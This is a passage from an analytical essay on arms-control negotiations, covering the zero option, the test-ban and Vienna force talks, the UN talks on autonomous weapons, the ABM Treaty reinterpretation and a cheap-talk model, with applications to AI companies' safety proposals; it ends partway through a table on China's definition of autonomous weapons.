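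Sceptics have an answer to much of this. In February 1955, the Soviet news agency was still calling for the immediate destruction of all nuclear stocks. *The Decade Under Khrushchev 1954-1964* (Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths, 1965) describes the Soviet position between September 1954 and May 1955 as oscillating. West Germany had joined NATO the day before the May offer, which gave Moscow an immediate reason to publish a plan that would send American troops home. Closing foreign bases would also have favoured the Soviet Union, because its troops could return to central Europe by train, while American troops would have had to cross an ocean.

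The troop cuts show that Soviet leaders wanted a smaller army, but not that they would have let foreign inspectors check its size. Nogee found that Soviet negotiators resisted effective control in later talks as well. Evangelista's case is therefore stronger on the conventional reductions than on the plan as a whole.

The American conduct looks bad if proposers are judged by what they do when the other side accepts, because Washington abandoned its own troop figures after Moscow had adopted them. Stassen's defence was that the West had suggested those figures under conditions that the Soviet Union expressly did not accept. This defence is reasonable, and the clause about foreign bases made it possible. Because Moscow had accepted only the figures and not the rest of the Western deal, the Americans never had to say whether they would have carried out the deal.

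Two years later, the United States put a new obstacle in a counterproposal. In June 1957, the Soviet Union reversed its policy and agreed to international control posts on its territory to supervise a nuclear test ban. The United States accepted "in principle" but then demanded that the same agreement end the production of nuclear material for weapons, under separate controls. Eisenhower had proposed such a production ban before, but not as a condition for ending tests. Nogee called this condition the joker in the American reply. A responder can evidently use a joker as easily as a proposer can, by accepting a measure and attaching a larger demand to it. The United States officially dropped the condition early in 1959, and the talks then turned to what a working inspection system would require.

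### The zero option

In December 1979, NATO decided to station 572 new American missiles in Western Europe and, at the same time, to offer Moscow talks about limiting such weapons. The Soviet Union already had hundreds of missiles aimed at Western Europe, including the new SS-20, which carried three warheads. The National Security Archive's *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision* traces the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty to NATO's decision.

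On 18 November 1981, President Ronald Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles if Moscow dismantled all of its SS-20s and the older missiles they were replacing. The offer became known as the zero option. Reagan was offering to give up missiles the United States had not yet deployed in exchange for missiles the Soviet Union had already built.

Several groups wanted the offer, for different reasons. *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option*, a study of the West German debate, reports that Chancellor Helmut Schmidt and his foreign minister pushed for a zero option to weaken a mass movement against the missiles. Its main advocate in the Pentagon was Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence who distrusted arms control. Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, objected that it was "not negotiable" and would make people suspect that Washington was using the talks as cover for a build-up.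 History News Network reports that Perle did not see this as a drawback. Perle also recalled that his superior, Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger, hesitated at first because "he was afraid that the Soviets would accept it", according to the same report.

Thomas Graham, who worked at the American arms control agency, recalled in ADST's *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016) that the proposal was seen as an attempt to sabotage the negotiations. Paul Nitze, who had to conduct them, was more generous. He told Time that the United States needed an opening position that would fit in a single paragraph of a speech and impress people at home and abroad. He evidently regarded zero as a starting point. The officials behind the offer wanted different things, so there is no simple answer to whether the United States would have carried out the deal in 1981.

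In the summer of 1982, Nitze tried to move on from it during a walk in the woods outside Geneva with his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky. *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter in a biography of Nitze, is named after the episode. Without authority from their governments, the two men worked out a compromise. Each side would have 75 missile launchers in Europe, and the American ones would carry only slow cruise missiles. The United States would keep the Pershing II, a ballistic missile that could hit its targets within minutes, out of Europe.

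The American and Soviet governments both rejected the compromise. Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker* reports that Perle opposed it and that Weinberger persuaded Reagan that he could not give up the Pershing II. The magazine thought the Kremlin had probably calculated that it could keep American missiles out of Europe altogether by waiting. It also observed that zero was hard to compromise on because it was absolute. Officials who wanted no agreement could defend the zero option as a matter of principle and reject anything less, but they were not solely to blame, because Moscow also refused the compromise.

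The American missiles began to arrive in late 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, then dropped the Soviet objections one by one. At a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, he offered to eliminate the missiles in Europe if each side could keep some elsewhere. Reagan's team accepted. Perle later told WGBH that accepting had been a "foolish mistake", and that the United States had then successfully pressed Moscow to give up the missiles it would have kept in Asia. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that any deal must also restrict Reagan's planned missile defences. By July he had agreed to eliminate the missiles worldwide and to include shorter-range missiles. The two leaders signed the INF Treaty that December, and their countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it, more than two thirds of them Soviet.

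Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Reagan's Zero Option* concludes that the experts who had dismissed the offer as propaganda were wrong, because the Soviet Union "folded" after the American missiles arrived. Deployment probably did help, because by 1987 Moscow could get American missiles removed by accepting zero. But the eventual treaty doesn't show what officials wanted in 1981. Historians now tend to think that Reagan sincerely wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons, though many of his advisers did not. Once Gorbachev had accepted, those who disliked the result could do little to stop it. General Bernard Rogers, NATO's supreme commander, warned against removing the missiles, but Reagan could hardly reject a proposal he had defended for more than five years.

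Inspections caused a similar surprise. American negotiators had asked for the right to inspect suspicious sites almost anywhere on short notice, which Soviet governments had always refused. In 1987 Moscow said it would accept intrusive inspections. American intelligence agencies and defence contractors then faced the prospect of Soviet inspectors in their own buildings, and Washington narrowed its demand. The treaty still allowed far more inspection than any earlier agreement between the two countries, so the Americans did want inspections, but they had asked for more than they were willing to accept themselves, perhaps because nobody had expected the Soviets to agree.

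### The draft treaty on weapons in space

In February 2008, Russia and China presented a draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament, the standing forum for arms negotiations in Geneva. Countries that joined the treaty would promise not to place weapons in orbit and not to use or threaten force against objects in space. The draft contained no binding system of verification and left the subject to a possible later protocol. The United States objected that nobody could verify the ban and that the draft still allowed countries to build and store ground-based anti-satellite weapons, such as the missile China had used to destroy one of its own satellites in January 2007.

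In June 2014, Russia and China submitted a revised draft that acknowledged the need for verification but still left the details for later. The United States repeated its objections. Verification is a real problem in space, because a satellite that can approach another to repair it may also be able to damage it. Still, governments could have negotiated over inspections before launch or rules for close approaches.

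This proposal resembles Gromyko's convention more than it does the zero option. Russia and China had good reason to want the United States to accept it. They feared that the United States would put missile defences in orbit, and the draft would have banned that while letting them keep their ground-based weapons. It was probably a one-sided offer that Russia and China also expected to benefit from if the United States refused, though historians do not yet have the kind of internal documents that settled similar questions about Stalin.

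The American objection to weak verification deserves the same scrutiny. President George W. Bush's administration announced in 2006 that it would oppose any new legal regime that limited American use of space, so it would probably have refused the 2008 draft even with excellent verification. President Barack Obama's 2010 policy allowed for arms control in space if it was fair and effectively verifiable, which makes the 2014 objection easier to take at face value. A government or company that objects to weak verification shows more good faith if it explains what verification it would accept.

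Later votes at the United Nations provide some evidence about the proposers. In 2022 the United States promised not to destructively test anti-satellite missiles, a narrow commitment that other countries can check because such tests leave debris. Russia and China voted against a General Assembly resolution that urged all countries to make the same promise. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution against nuclear weapons in orbit, while China abstained. Russia replied that a 1967 treaty already banned such weapons and that the Council should call for a ban on all weapons in space. That may be a reason to find the resolution inadequate, but a government that wanted all weapons out of space could have reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons without giving anything up.

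### When accepting exposes a bluff

Gorbachev's acceptance bound American officials who had never wanted the zero option. But accepting a suspicious offer exposes a bluff only under certain conditions, so this case doesn't justify accepting every such offer.

A responder can test whether a proposal is sincere by accepting it, but only if it could live with the deal. Stalin could not test Baruch's sincerity this way, because he might have ended up with foreign managers in his uranium mines while his scientists were trying to build a bomb. A responder that accepts without meaning to comply is also bluffing, and it may be the one that has to back out.

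The government receiving such an offer must also accept all of it, including the clause it was expected to refuse. The Soviet plan of 1955 adopted the West's troop figures but added a demand about foreign bases, so Washington could say the plan was not what it had proposed. Gorbachev succeeded in 1987 because he dropped every condition of his own that the Americans objected to.

If the responder has to disarm, open its laboratories or delay a product before the proposer does anything, it may lose a great deal before it discovers that the offer was false. Accepting is much safer when both sides act at the same time, or when the responder can easily reverse its own first step. The proposer's obligations also need dates and measurable terms, because otherwise nobody can tell whether it has met them.

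Finally, the proposer must have something to lose by retreating. Reagan had made his offer on live television and repeated it to allies whose governments had risked their popularity over the missiles. Few voters in 1955 knew or cared how many soldiers Stassen had once been willing to accept. Delay makes retreating easier because changing circumstances give the proposer honest reasons to change its mind, as the growth of nuclear stocks did in the 1950s. A quick acceptance leaves the proposer with fewer excuses, although even a prompt retreat may only mean that a new faction has won an argument at home.

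Accepting a one-sided offer would leave the responder vulnerable, so the better response is to accept the stated aim and add the missing term. Washington could have offered Gromyko a ban with inspections from the first day, and it could have offered Moscow and Beijing a space treaty that also covered ground-based weapons. If the proposer then refused, it would have to explain why it opposed its own stated aim.

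In Amodei's proposals of September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit evaluators whatever anyone else did, so it could not have been counting on a refusal. The proposed joint limit on the speed of development did need other companies to agree. A competitor that suspected Amodei of not wanting the limit could offer to sign one at once, with a date and a measurable ceiling. Anthropic would then have to sign or show why its lawyers needed the antitrust exemption first. Altman saw no need to wait for the exemption, but he named no ceiling, so Anthropic had nothing to sign.

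## Talking without committing

A company or government that does not want to accept a limit, or is not ready to, seldom has to refuse it. It can welcome the proposal and discuss it without committing to it. Suppose an AI company proposes that no company release a new model until outside testers have examined it. A competitor could praise the idea, agree to talks, and continue releasing models as before.

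| Form | What the competitor might say | A possible honest reason |
|---|---|---|
| Welcome the proposal | "This is an important contribution." | It has not studied the terms yet. |
| Agree in principle | "We support outside testing." | It shares the aim, but the details decide the cost. |
| Refer it to experts | "Our engineers should first find out what such tests can detect." | Nobody knows whether the tests work. |
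| Dispute the data or the agenda | "Your figures on past incidents are wrong." | They are wrong. |
| Insist on consensus | "Every company must agree on the rules first." | One company outside the rules could make them useless. |
| Renew the mandate | "The working group needs another year." | It has made progress and has not finished. |

A party that wants no agreement can give the same reasons as one that does, so it is hard to infer a party's motive from how it answers. A party is stalling only if it opposes an agreement and gains from delay. A company that wants outside testing is being cautious if it waits six months because the tests will be better by then. A company that opposes testing and gains nothing from talks will usually just say no.

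### When it pays to keep talking

*False Negotiations* (Glozman, Barak-Corren and Yaniv, 2015) studies parties that negotiate with no intention of reaching an agreement. Such a party expects to do better by waiting than by accepting anything the other side would offer now, but it would lose something by walking out. One example is a company facing a strict regulator who will soon leave office. The company would like to wait for a more lenient successor, but if it breaks off the talks, the regulator might seek harsher legislation or make a deal with a competitor.

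Suppose a deal today is worth 100 to the company, a deal with the successor is worth 160, and the company gets nothing if the regulator ends the talks first. If *s* is the chance that the talks survive until the successor arrives, stalling is worth 160*s* on average, which is more than 100 when *s* is above 62.5 per cent. The company therefore has to be difficult enough to avoid a deal but friendly enough that the regulator keeps negotiating. A firm deadline, or a competitor ready to sign, could lower *s* enough that the company would rather settle.

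Glozman and colleagues tested this idea on 19 pairs of students. One student in each pair represented a technology company that wanted a permit and a $400 million grant to expand a factory. The other represented a ministry that wanted to pay less and have the factory hire local workers. They negotiated by instant message in three 20-minute sessions over a week. In ten pairs, the company scored best by reaching an agreement. In the other nine, the researchers also told the company's representative that the ministry's official would soon retire and that a more generous one would take over, so the company scored best by avoiding a deal while keeping the ministry in the talks. The researchers did not suggest tactics to either side.

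Nine of the ten sincere pairs reached an agreement, compared with two of the nine false ones. The two kinds of company negotiator also behaved differently.

| Average for each company negotiator | False | Sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Messages about the actual terms | 8.0 | 16.6 |
| Statements in favour of cooperation | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| Appeals to outside constraints | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Minutes before the first concrete offer | 27 | 17 |
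| Seconds taken to answer a message | 33 | 20 |

The constraints were mostly bosses, investors and shareholders that the instructions had never mentioned. Four of the nine false negotiators also chose to attend the second session as a representative without the power to sign, which no sincere negotiator did. They agreed to every request for extra emails but to none for an extra live chat.

The false negotiators' partners did not detect the deception. On a five-point scale of how much the other side wanted no agreement at all, partners rated the false negotiators 2.2 on average and the sincere ones 2.0. But they found the false negotiators more frustrating, less professional and worse on every other scale the researchers used.

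This is a small study, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which set a lower bar for differences in the predicted direction. By the usual two-tailed standard, the slower replies and later offers could be due to chance, but the differences in cooperative talk, invented constraints, discussion of the terms and use of representatives would still be statistically significant. With so few pairs, the study could also have missed a moderate ability to spot a false partner. Because the researchers assigned the motive, the study shows how people with that motive behave but not how common it is among real negotiators. The constraints that real negotiators cite may also exist, as they usually do when a chief executive mentions shareholders.

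Glozman and colleagues suggested that Iran's nuclear talks might be a real case of talking without committing. They quoted Hassan Rouhani, a former negotiator who had become president, as saying that Iran had installed equipment at its Isfahan plant during talks with the Europeans. But Rouhani was also president when Iran accepted limits on its programme in 2015, so a government that gains from delay in one round of talks can still want a deal in a later one.

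### The nuclear test-ban talks

In April 1958, President Eisenhower proposed that experts study how to detect secret nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a test ban was a political question, but agreed after Eisenhower called such studies "necessary preliminaries" to carrying out political decisions. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (comprehensive test-ban treaty), by Richards and Zavales (1996), reports that Moscow thought a treaty would follow the studies, while Washington wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, but the State Department sent three junior observers.

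The experts met in Geneva that July and August. They quickly agreed that monitors could detect tests in the air and at sea. Underground tests were harder because an explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, and the experts had data from only one underground nuclear test. Soviet delegates wanted 100 to 110 monitoring posts and an American report called for about 650. Both sides accepted a British plan for 160 to 170. Its author expected the network to identify 90 per cent of events as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the unidentified events, between 20 and 100 a year. The experts left open who would decide on an inspection. The West wanted one after every unexplained event, and Moscow wanted a veto.

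Formal negotiations opened on 31 October 1958, and the delegates argued about the agenda for three weeks before going ahead without one. In January 1959 the Americans presented data from new tests suggesting that the network would be reliable only for explosions above about 20 kilotons. An American physicist then calculated that exploding a bomb in a large cavern could make its signal up to 300 times weaker. Soviet negotiators refused to consider the data because the Americans had used the wrong seismographs, and asked why a country that was serious about a ban was inventing ways to cheat.

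The American estimates were badly wrong. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, seismologists knew that the true number was about zero. But officials probably believed the estimates at the time. In the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, a scientist tells colleagues in private that the new data were considerably more reliable than the old. The estimates were also convenient. The same memorandum records the view that the United States would be in a far better public relations position if the talks broke down over controls than over its demand for wider disarmament.

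The Soviet complaint about the seismographs looks more like a pretext, but Soviet scientists also made better points. They noted that fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded the main explosions had properly calibrated instruments. They also wanted to exclude readings from distances at which the Earth's interior weakens the signal, because those readings made the explosions seem smaller.

The two governments then bargained over how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow each year. Washington wanted about 20 in 1960, 8 to 10 in late 1962 and 7 by March 1963. Moscow proposed 3 in 1961, later argued that no inspections were necessary, and returned to 2 or 3 after the Cuban missile crisis. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued that both sides had tacitly given up their original objections, since the United States evidently needed only a few inspections and the Soviet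 Union evidently did not think three would expose its secrets.

The gap between three and seven inspections was wider than it looked, because the negotiators had not agreed on what an inspection was. At the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, which had taken over the talks, the American delegate quoted Secretary of State Dean Rusk's question, "the number of what?" The question was fair. The Soviet Union had once proposed to allow an inspection only when seismographs had narrowed an event's location to an area of 200 square kilometres. Richards and Zavales report that when the United States set off a nuclear device in New Mexico in 1961, the estimated location was so far off that the real site lay outside an area of that size.

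The strongest evidence of stalling comes from August 1961. The three nuclear powers at the talks had not tested for almost three years, but the Soviet Union then began its largest series of tests yet, which it had clearly been preparing for some time. An American panel concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the preliminary research during the pause. The pause benefited Moscow, but it also spared people the fallout from three more years of testing.

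On 2 July 1963, Khrushchev said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water without a pause in underground tests. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and finished in ten days. They worked from a draft that the West had presented in August 1962 and the Soviet Union had rejected. The treaty did not mention inspections, since each country could detect the banned tests with its own instruments. A compromise of five inspections might not have produced a complete ban, because President Kennedy probably lacked the votes for one in the Senate.

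### The Vienna talks on troops in Europe

From 1973 to 1989, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact negotiated in Vienna about reducing their forces in central Europe, but they never signed a treaty. *Negotiating European Security* (Brady, 1981) explains why neither side was in a hurry. Moscow joined the talks because the West had agreed in return to attend a broader conference on European security. President Nixon's administration was resisting demands in the Senate to bring American troops home from West Germany, and the talks gave it "an argument for delay" because the United States might be able to trade its withdrawals for Soviet ones. Both sides could get these benefits, which were side effects in Iklé's sense, without reaching an agreement.

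The two alliances came to share a stated goal of 700,000 ground troops each, but disagreed about how many the Warsaw Pact already had.

| | Warsaw Pact ground troops in 1976 | Cut needed to reach 700,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Western count | More than 960,000 | More than 260,000 |
| Eastern count | 805,000 | 105,000 |

NATO would have had to cut about 91,000 soldiers. For each of those, the Warsaw Pact would have had to cut nearly three by the Western count but only slightly more than one by its own, so the dispute about data was a dispute about the main term of the treaty.

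The discrepancy in troop counts may have begun honestly. Brady suggests that the West counted everyone in an army uniform, while the East counted only people doing jobs that armies normally do. The West asked for figures broken down by division to find the source of the discrepancy. The East refused, saying that the West wanted to learn how Eastern forces were organised, which the figures would also have revealed.

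In June 1978, at the talks on mutual and balanced force reductions (MBFR), the East accepted the principle of equal ceilings, provided that the West accepted the Eastern count. This condition removed most of the concession's value. Both sides updated their figures in 1980, but the gap was still about 150,000 troops. Mutz wrote in *MBFR* that there was nothing to celebrate on the talks' tenth anniversary. Early in 1988, the Federation of American Scientists described the talks as still deadlocked over troop data and verification.

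The Vienna talks fit the theory of false negotiation imperfectly, because it is hard to identify a victim. According to Brady, nobody who prepared the talks expected early and significant cuts. Bluth, who studied newly opened archives, found that the Warsaw Pact sought to preserve its advantages while limiting West Germany's forces, so Western negotiators had reason to be wary. But talks that produced no agreement were also useful to Western governments. Brady wrote in 1981, after the pressure to withdraw American troops had eased, that the United States needed continuing arms-control discussions to win public support for higher defence spending.

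New talks opened in Vienna in March 1989 and produced a treaty in November 1990. By then Gorbachev had announced large cuts in the Soviet army on his own. The negotiators also made their task easier by limiting tanks, artillery, aircraft and other equipment across all of Europe, including the western Soviet Union. They no longer had to settle how many soldiers had been in central Europe in 1976.

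### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. Broadly, these are weapons that select and attack targets without further human approval, though states dispute the exact definition. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Each time the parties have renewed the mandate for the talks, its wording has moved closer to a treaty.

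| Year | What the parties agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Hold an informal meeting of experts to discuss the questions |
| 2016 | Set up a formal group of governmental experts |
| 2023 | Have the group formulate elements of an instrument, without deciding what kind of instrument |
| 2026 | Have the group develop an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be binding |

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* and the UN's *Final report* (2025) document how the first mandates for talks on autonomous weapons led to the Group of Governmental Experts. No government had to accept a limit on its weapons at any point in this process. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* says the 2025 annual meeting of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons lasted 31 minutes. Delegates skipped the general debate and set the dates of the next meetings.

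The experts finished the work they had been given in 2023. According to a UN transcript, their chair told a preparatory meeting that they had adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Some of the support was guarded. Turkey's delegation said it was ready to join the consensus on a "clear understanding" about the elements, and it put that understanding on the record.

When the parties met for their Review Conference on 16 November, treaty supporters had a text to work from and a large majority. In August, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. In October, 163 states backed a call in a General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, formally proposed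 negotiating a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal.

The consensus rule allowed those three to block agreement. Even without a determined opponent, unanimity among 128 parties is hard to reach. If each party independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all would accept it would be only about 28 per cent.

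Russia's procedural objections also led to the cancellation of some formal sessions, according to diplomats cited in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), and delegates argued over a few words until after four in the morning on the final night. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the talks produced a two-year mandate to develop an instrument, but not to negotiate a binding treaty. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said that the parties would write the text first and decide at the end whether some or all of it should be binding, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*. The procedural disputes also prevented the Review Conference from reviewing how countries were carrying out the existing convention.

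Russia came closest to stalling in these talks. It opposed a treaty, drew out the proceedings and left with two more years in which no new treaty would restrict its weapons. But unlike the students in the experiment, Russia did not hide its aim. Everyone in Geneva knew it was refusing, and because decisions required consensus, its refusal led to another round of talks. A government that opposes a binding treaty may also sincerely prefer voluntary standards, and the test of the American position is whether Washington helps write such standards before 2028. Military need cannot fully explain resistance to a protocol. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reported that Ukraine, which is at war and uses many drones, was among the countries that supported or could accept one.

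A serious argument for the consensus rule is that a treaty without the main military powers would not bind the armies most likely to use these weapons. Supporters of a treaty could still negotiate one elsewhere, as governments did in 1997 when they banned anti-personnel landmines without the United States, Russia or China. InfoCom reported that some observers and former military officials want countries to prepare for that option. Even if countries never use it, the prospect of a treaty written without the opponents gives those opponents a reason to compromise in Geneva.

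### Whether talk without agreement is worth having

The case against such talks is that they use up time and relieve the pressure for something better. By November 2026, governments had been discussing autonomous weapons for 13 years, while armies were making their weapons more autonomous. One purpose of the Vienna talks from the beginning was to relieve pressure, and this worked, as most of the American troops stayed.

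The test-ban talks are a more complicated example, because a modest agreement may have relieved more pressure than the years of talk before it. Public alarm about fallout did much to start the talks, and the partial treaty addressed that alarm by moving the tests underground. Six countries then carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in three decades, about one a week. Governments did not agree on the text of a complete ban until 1996.

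But the talks had also produced the 1962 draft, so when Khrushchev changed his position, a treaty followed within weeks. The dispute over earthquakes led the United States to spend many times more on seismology. By the late 1960s, scientists could monitor underground tests to the standard Washington had demanded in 1963, without the network that the experts had designed, but by then the political opportunity had passed.

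The effect of the Vienna talks is harder to establish. The 1990 treaty gave the two alliances equal ceilings, which the East had accepted in principle twelve years earlier, and each side's negotiators had spent those years learning what the other wanted to inspect. Gorbachev's decision to give up the Soviet advantage was probably much more important, since without it another decade of talks might have produced only more troop figures.

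Talks are most useful when they produce a specific text or verification method that later negotiators can use. The Geneva group's elements meet that standard better than a general exchange of views, whether about weapons or, as between Washington and Beijing, AI.

The downside of talking depends on what the parties may do in the meantime. The negotiating powers suspended nuclear testing for most of the first three years of the test-ban talks, whereas the governments discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva have kept developing them throughout. AI companies release new models every few months, so during two years of talks without a pause they would release several generations of the systems under discussion. A company that suspects a rival of stalling could ask for a standstill while they talk. It would need to specify whether the standstill covers preparation as well as release, since the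 Soviet Union prepared during the testing moratorium for the tests it resumed in 1961.

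## Ambiguity in replies and agreed texts

If two companies agree to a standstill without settling whether it covers preparation, each can later interpret the agreement in its own favour. They may have left the question open by accident, or because both knew they would never agree on an answer. The ambiguity may also be strategic, if one of them wanted a loophole.

Suppose a company promises that outsiders will test every "major" model before release. If its chief executive chose "major" so that the public would expect the next model to be tested but the lawyers could still exempt it, the ambiguity is strategic. If the executive wrote the sentence in a hurry and never considered whether upgrades count as major, the ambiguity is careless. If the company has already decided to skip outside testing for a model that anyone would call major, the promise is a lie, because it is false on every reasonable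 reading.

Diplomats usually credit Henry Kissinger with the phrase "constructive ambiguity", which means that both sides knowingly leave a point unresolved so that they can agree on the rest. Two companies might knowingly disagree about whether an upgrade counts as a major model and still sign an agreement because they agree about every other model. Neither deceives the other, although the public may think they have settled more than they have.

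Asking what the word means often helps to tell these cases apart. A careless drafter can usually answer. Someone who wants the loophole will change the subject or offer another undefined word. Two sides that knowingly left the word undefined will give different answers, and neither side will be surprised by the other's. But a company may also decline to define "major" for an honest reason, such as fearing that next year's models will make any definition absurd.

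### Why opposed interests make words coarse

A speaker can be vague without wanting to be. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who advises a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The sender loses nothing by giving the advice, and the receiver can't check it. The paper shows that when the two want different things, the sender can convey only a rough range in which the truth lies.

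To apply the model to AI, suppose company A has found a flaw that also affects the AI systems of its rival, B. A knows how dangerous the flaw is, measured by a number *t* that is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. B must choose how long to pause its work, on the same scale. B wants to pause for exactly *t*, but A wants B to pause for *t* + *b*, because a longer pause gives A time to get ahead. Each company's loss is the square of the difference between the actual pause and the one it wants.

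Exact numbers won't work here. If B believed every number it heard, A would always add *b*, B would learn to subtract it, and A would add more. A few broad words can work, because A can exaggerate only by moving up to the next word, which may bring a much longer pause than A wants.

When B hears a word, it chooses the pause in the middle of the range that the word covers. At the boundary between two ranges, A must be indifferent between the two words, so the pause A wants there must lie halfway between the two that B would choose. This requires each range to be 4*b* longer than the one below it. If the shortest range has length *x*, then *N* ranges have a total length of *Nx* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *x* must be positive, 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* must be below 1. The largest whole number *N* that meets this condition is the most messages B can usefully tell apart.

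With *b* = 0.05, the expression comes to 0.6 for three words and 1.2 for four, so A can use three at most.

| A's message | Danger it covers | Pause B chooses |
|---|---|---|
| "Minor" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "Serious" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| "Grave" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

Suppose the danger is 0.40, so that A wants a pause of 0.45. If A says "serious", the pause is too short by 0.15. If it says "grave", the pause is too long by 0.28, so A does better to say "serious", which is the truth. "Grave" covers more than half the scale because A's words are least precise in the direction it would like to exaggerate. A smaller conflict of interest allows more words, with seven when *b* is 0.01 but only two when it is 0.1. Once *b* reaches 0.25, A's words convey no information about the danger.

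A loses from this vagueness too. Its average loss is about 0.018 with three words, but would be 0.0025 if it could always convince B of the exact danger. A is therefore vague because B would not believe anything more exact, rather than to gain an advantage. Letting B check the danger would help both companies. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this kind of talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie.

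The basic model has one sender, who gives one message about one question, faces no penalty for lying and has a bias that the receiver knows. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) reviews variants that drop some of these assumptions, and in several of them the receiver learns more of the truth. In the paper's own variant, messages sometimes go astray. It cites an example in which one player sends a carrier pigeon in only one of two situations, and the pigeon arrives half the time. If no pigeon arrives, the other player can't be sure that none was sent, and this uncertainty can make communication possible where a reliable messenger would have conveyed nothing. Informal hints between governments may work in a similar way.

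A receiver can also consult several senders. In theory, if the senders know about more than one dimension of a problem, they can together reveal everything. Vespa and Wilson tested this in the laboratory in *Communication with Multiple Senders* and found that senders exaggerated and receivers usually learned only part of the truth.

The model is also limited when applied to agreed texts, because its receiver knows exactly what range each word covers. Governments that sign a treaty may not know this, and they can revisit a word's meaning years later, when one of them has a new reason to care about it.

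### The ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 strictly limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. In 1983, President Reagan began the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme whose scientists hoped to shoot down missiles with lasers and other weapons in space. On 6 October 1985, his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed the United States to develop and test such systems if they relied on new physical principles. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, had worked out the argument for this reading.

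| Wording in the treaty and its agreed statements | Traditional reading | Reagan administration's reading in 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| An ABM system is one "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars | These were the usual parts in 1972, and a laser that does the same job also counts | Only these kinds of parts count |
| Neither side may develop, test or deploy space-based ABM systems | The ban covers lasers in space | The ban covers only 1972 technology in space |
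| Limits on systems "based on other physical principles" would be "subject to discussion" | Neither side may deploy even a land-based laser until both amend the treaty | This is the only provision on new technology, and it leaves development and testing free |

Sofaer's reading had some support in the text. If lasers already counted as ABM systems, it is odd that the negotiators wrote a separate statement about new physical principles. Defenders of the traditional reading replied that the statement dealt with fixed land-based weapons, which each side could develop and test but not deploy. Sofaer also argued that Soviet negotiators had resisted a ban on future technology, so the United States should not be bound by a limit that the Soviet Union had never clearly accepted.

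But by 1985 the Soviet government was insisting on the traditional reading, so it is hard to argue that Moscow thought itself free of the ban. Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation, rejected the new reading, though Paul Nitze, another member, came to support it. The Reagan administration's own earlier reports to Congress had applied the ban to directed-energy weapons such as lasers. Senator Sam Nunn studied the record in 1987 and concluded that the Senate had approved the treaty on the traditional reading.

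Eight days after McFarlane's interview, Secretary of State George Shultz said the new reading was fully justified but that the programme would keep to the traditional one. Congress later barred spending on tests that would break the traditional limits. When the Senate approved the INF Treaty in 1988, it added a condition that the United States would interpret that treaty as the president and the Senate had understood it at the time. The Clinton administration formally returned to the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty in 1993.

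Soviet negotiators had an honest reason in 1972 not to write rules for devices that nobody could yet describe, so this history is poor evidence that anyone planted a loophole. Officials used the ambiguity strategically later, when they wanted to test a new technology and looked for a reading that allowed it. The treaty had set up a joint commission where the two governments could settle such questions, but McFarlane announced the new reading before the United States had raised it there.

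### China's definition of an autonomous weapon

In April 2018, at UN talks on autonomous weapons, China's delegation said it wanted a short protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Campaigners briefly counted China among the countries that supported a ban. China had also submitted a position paper listing five characteristics of the weapons it had in mind.

| Characteristic in China's paper | A weapon that would seem to fall outside |
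|---|---|
| It carries enough payload to kill | A drone that only watches or jams |
| No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task | A drone whose operator approves the target |
| Nobody can stop it once it has started | A missile with a command to abort |
| It kills regardless of conditions, situations or targets | A weapon that attacks only tanks |
| It learns on its own and exceeds human expectations | A weapon whose software stays fixed in use |

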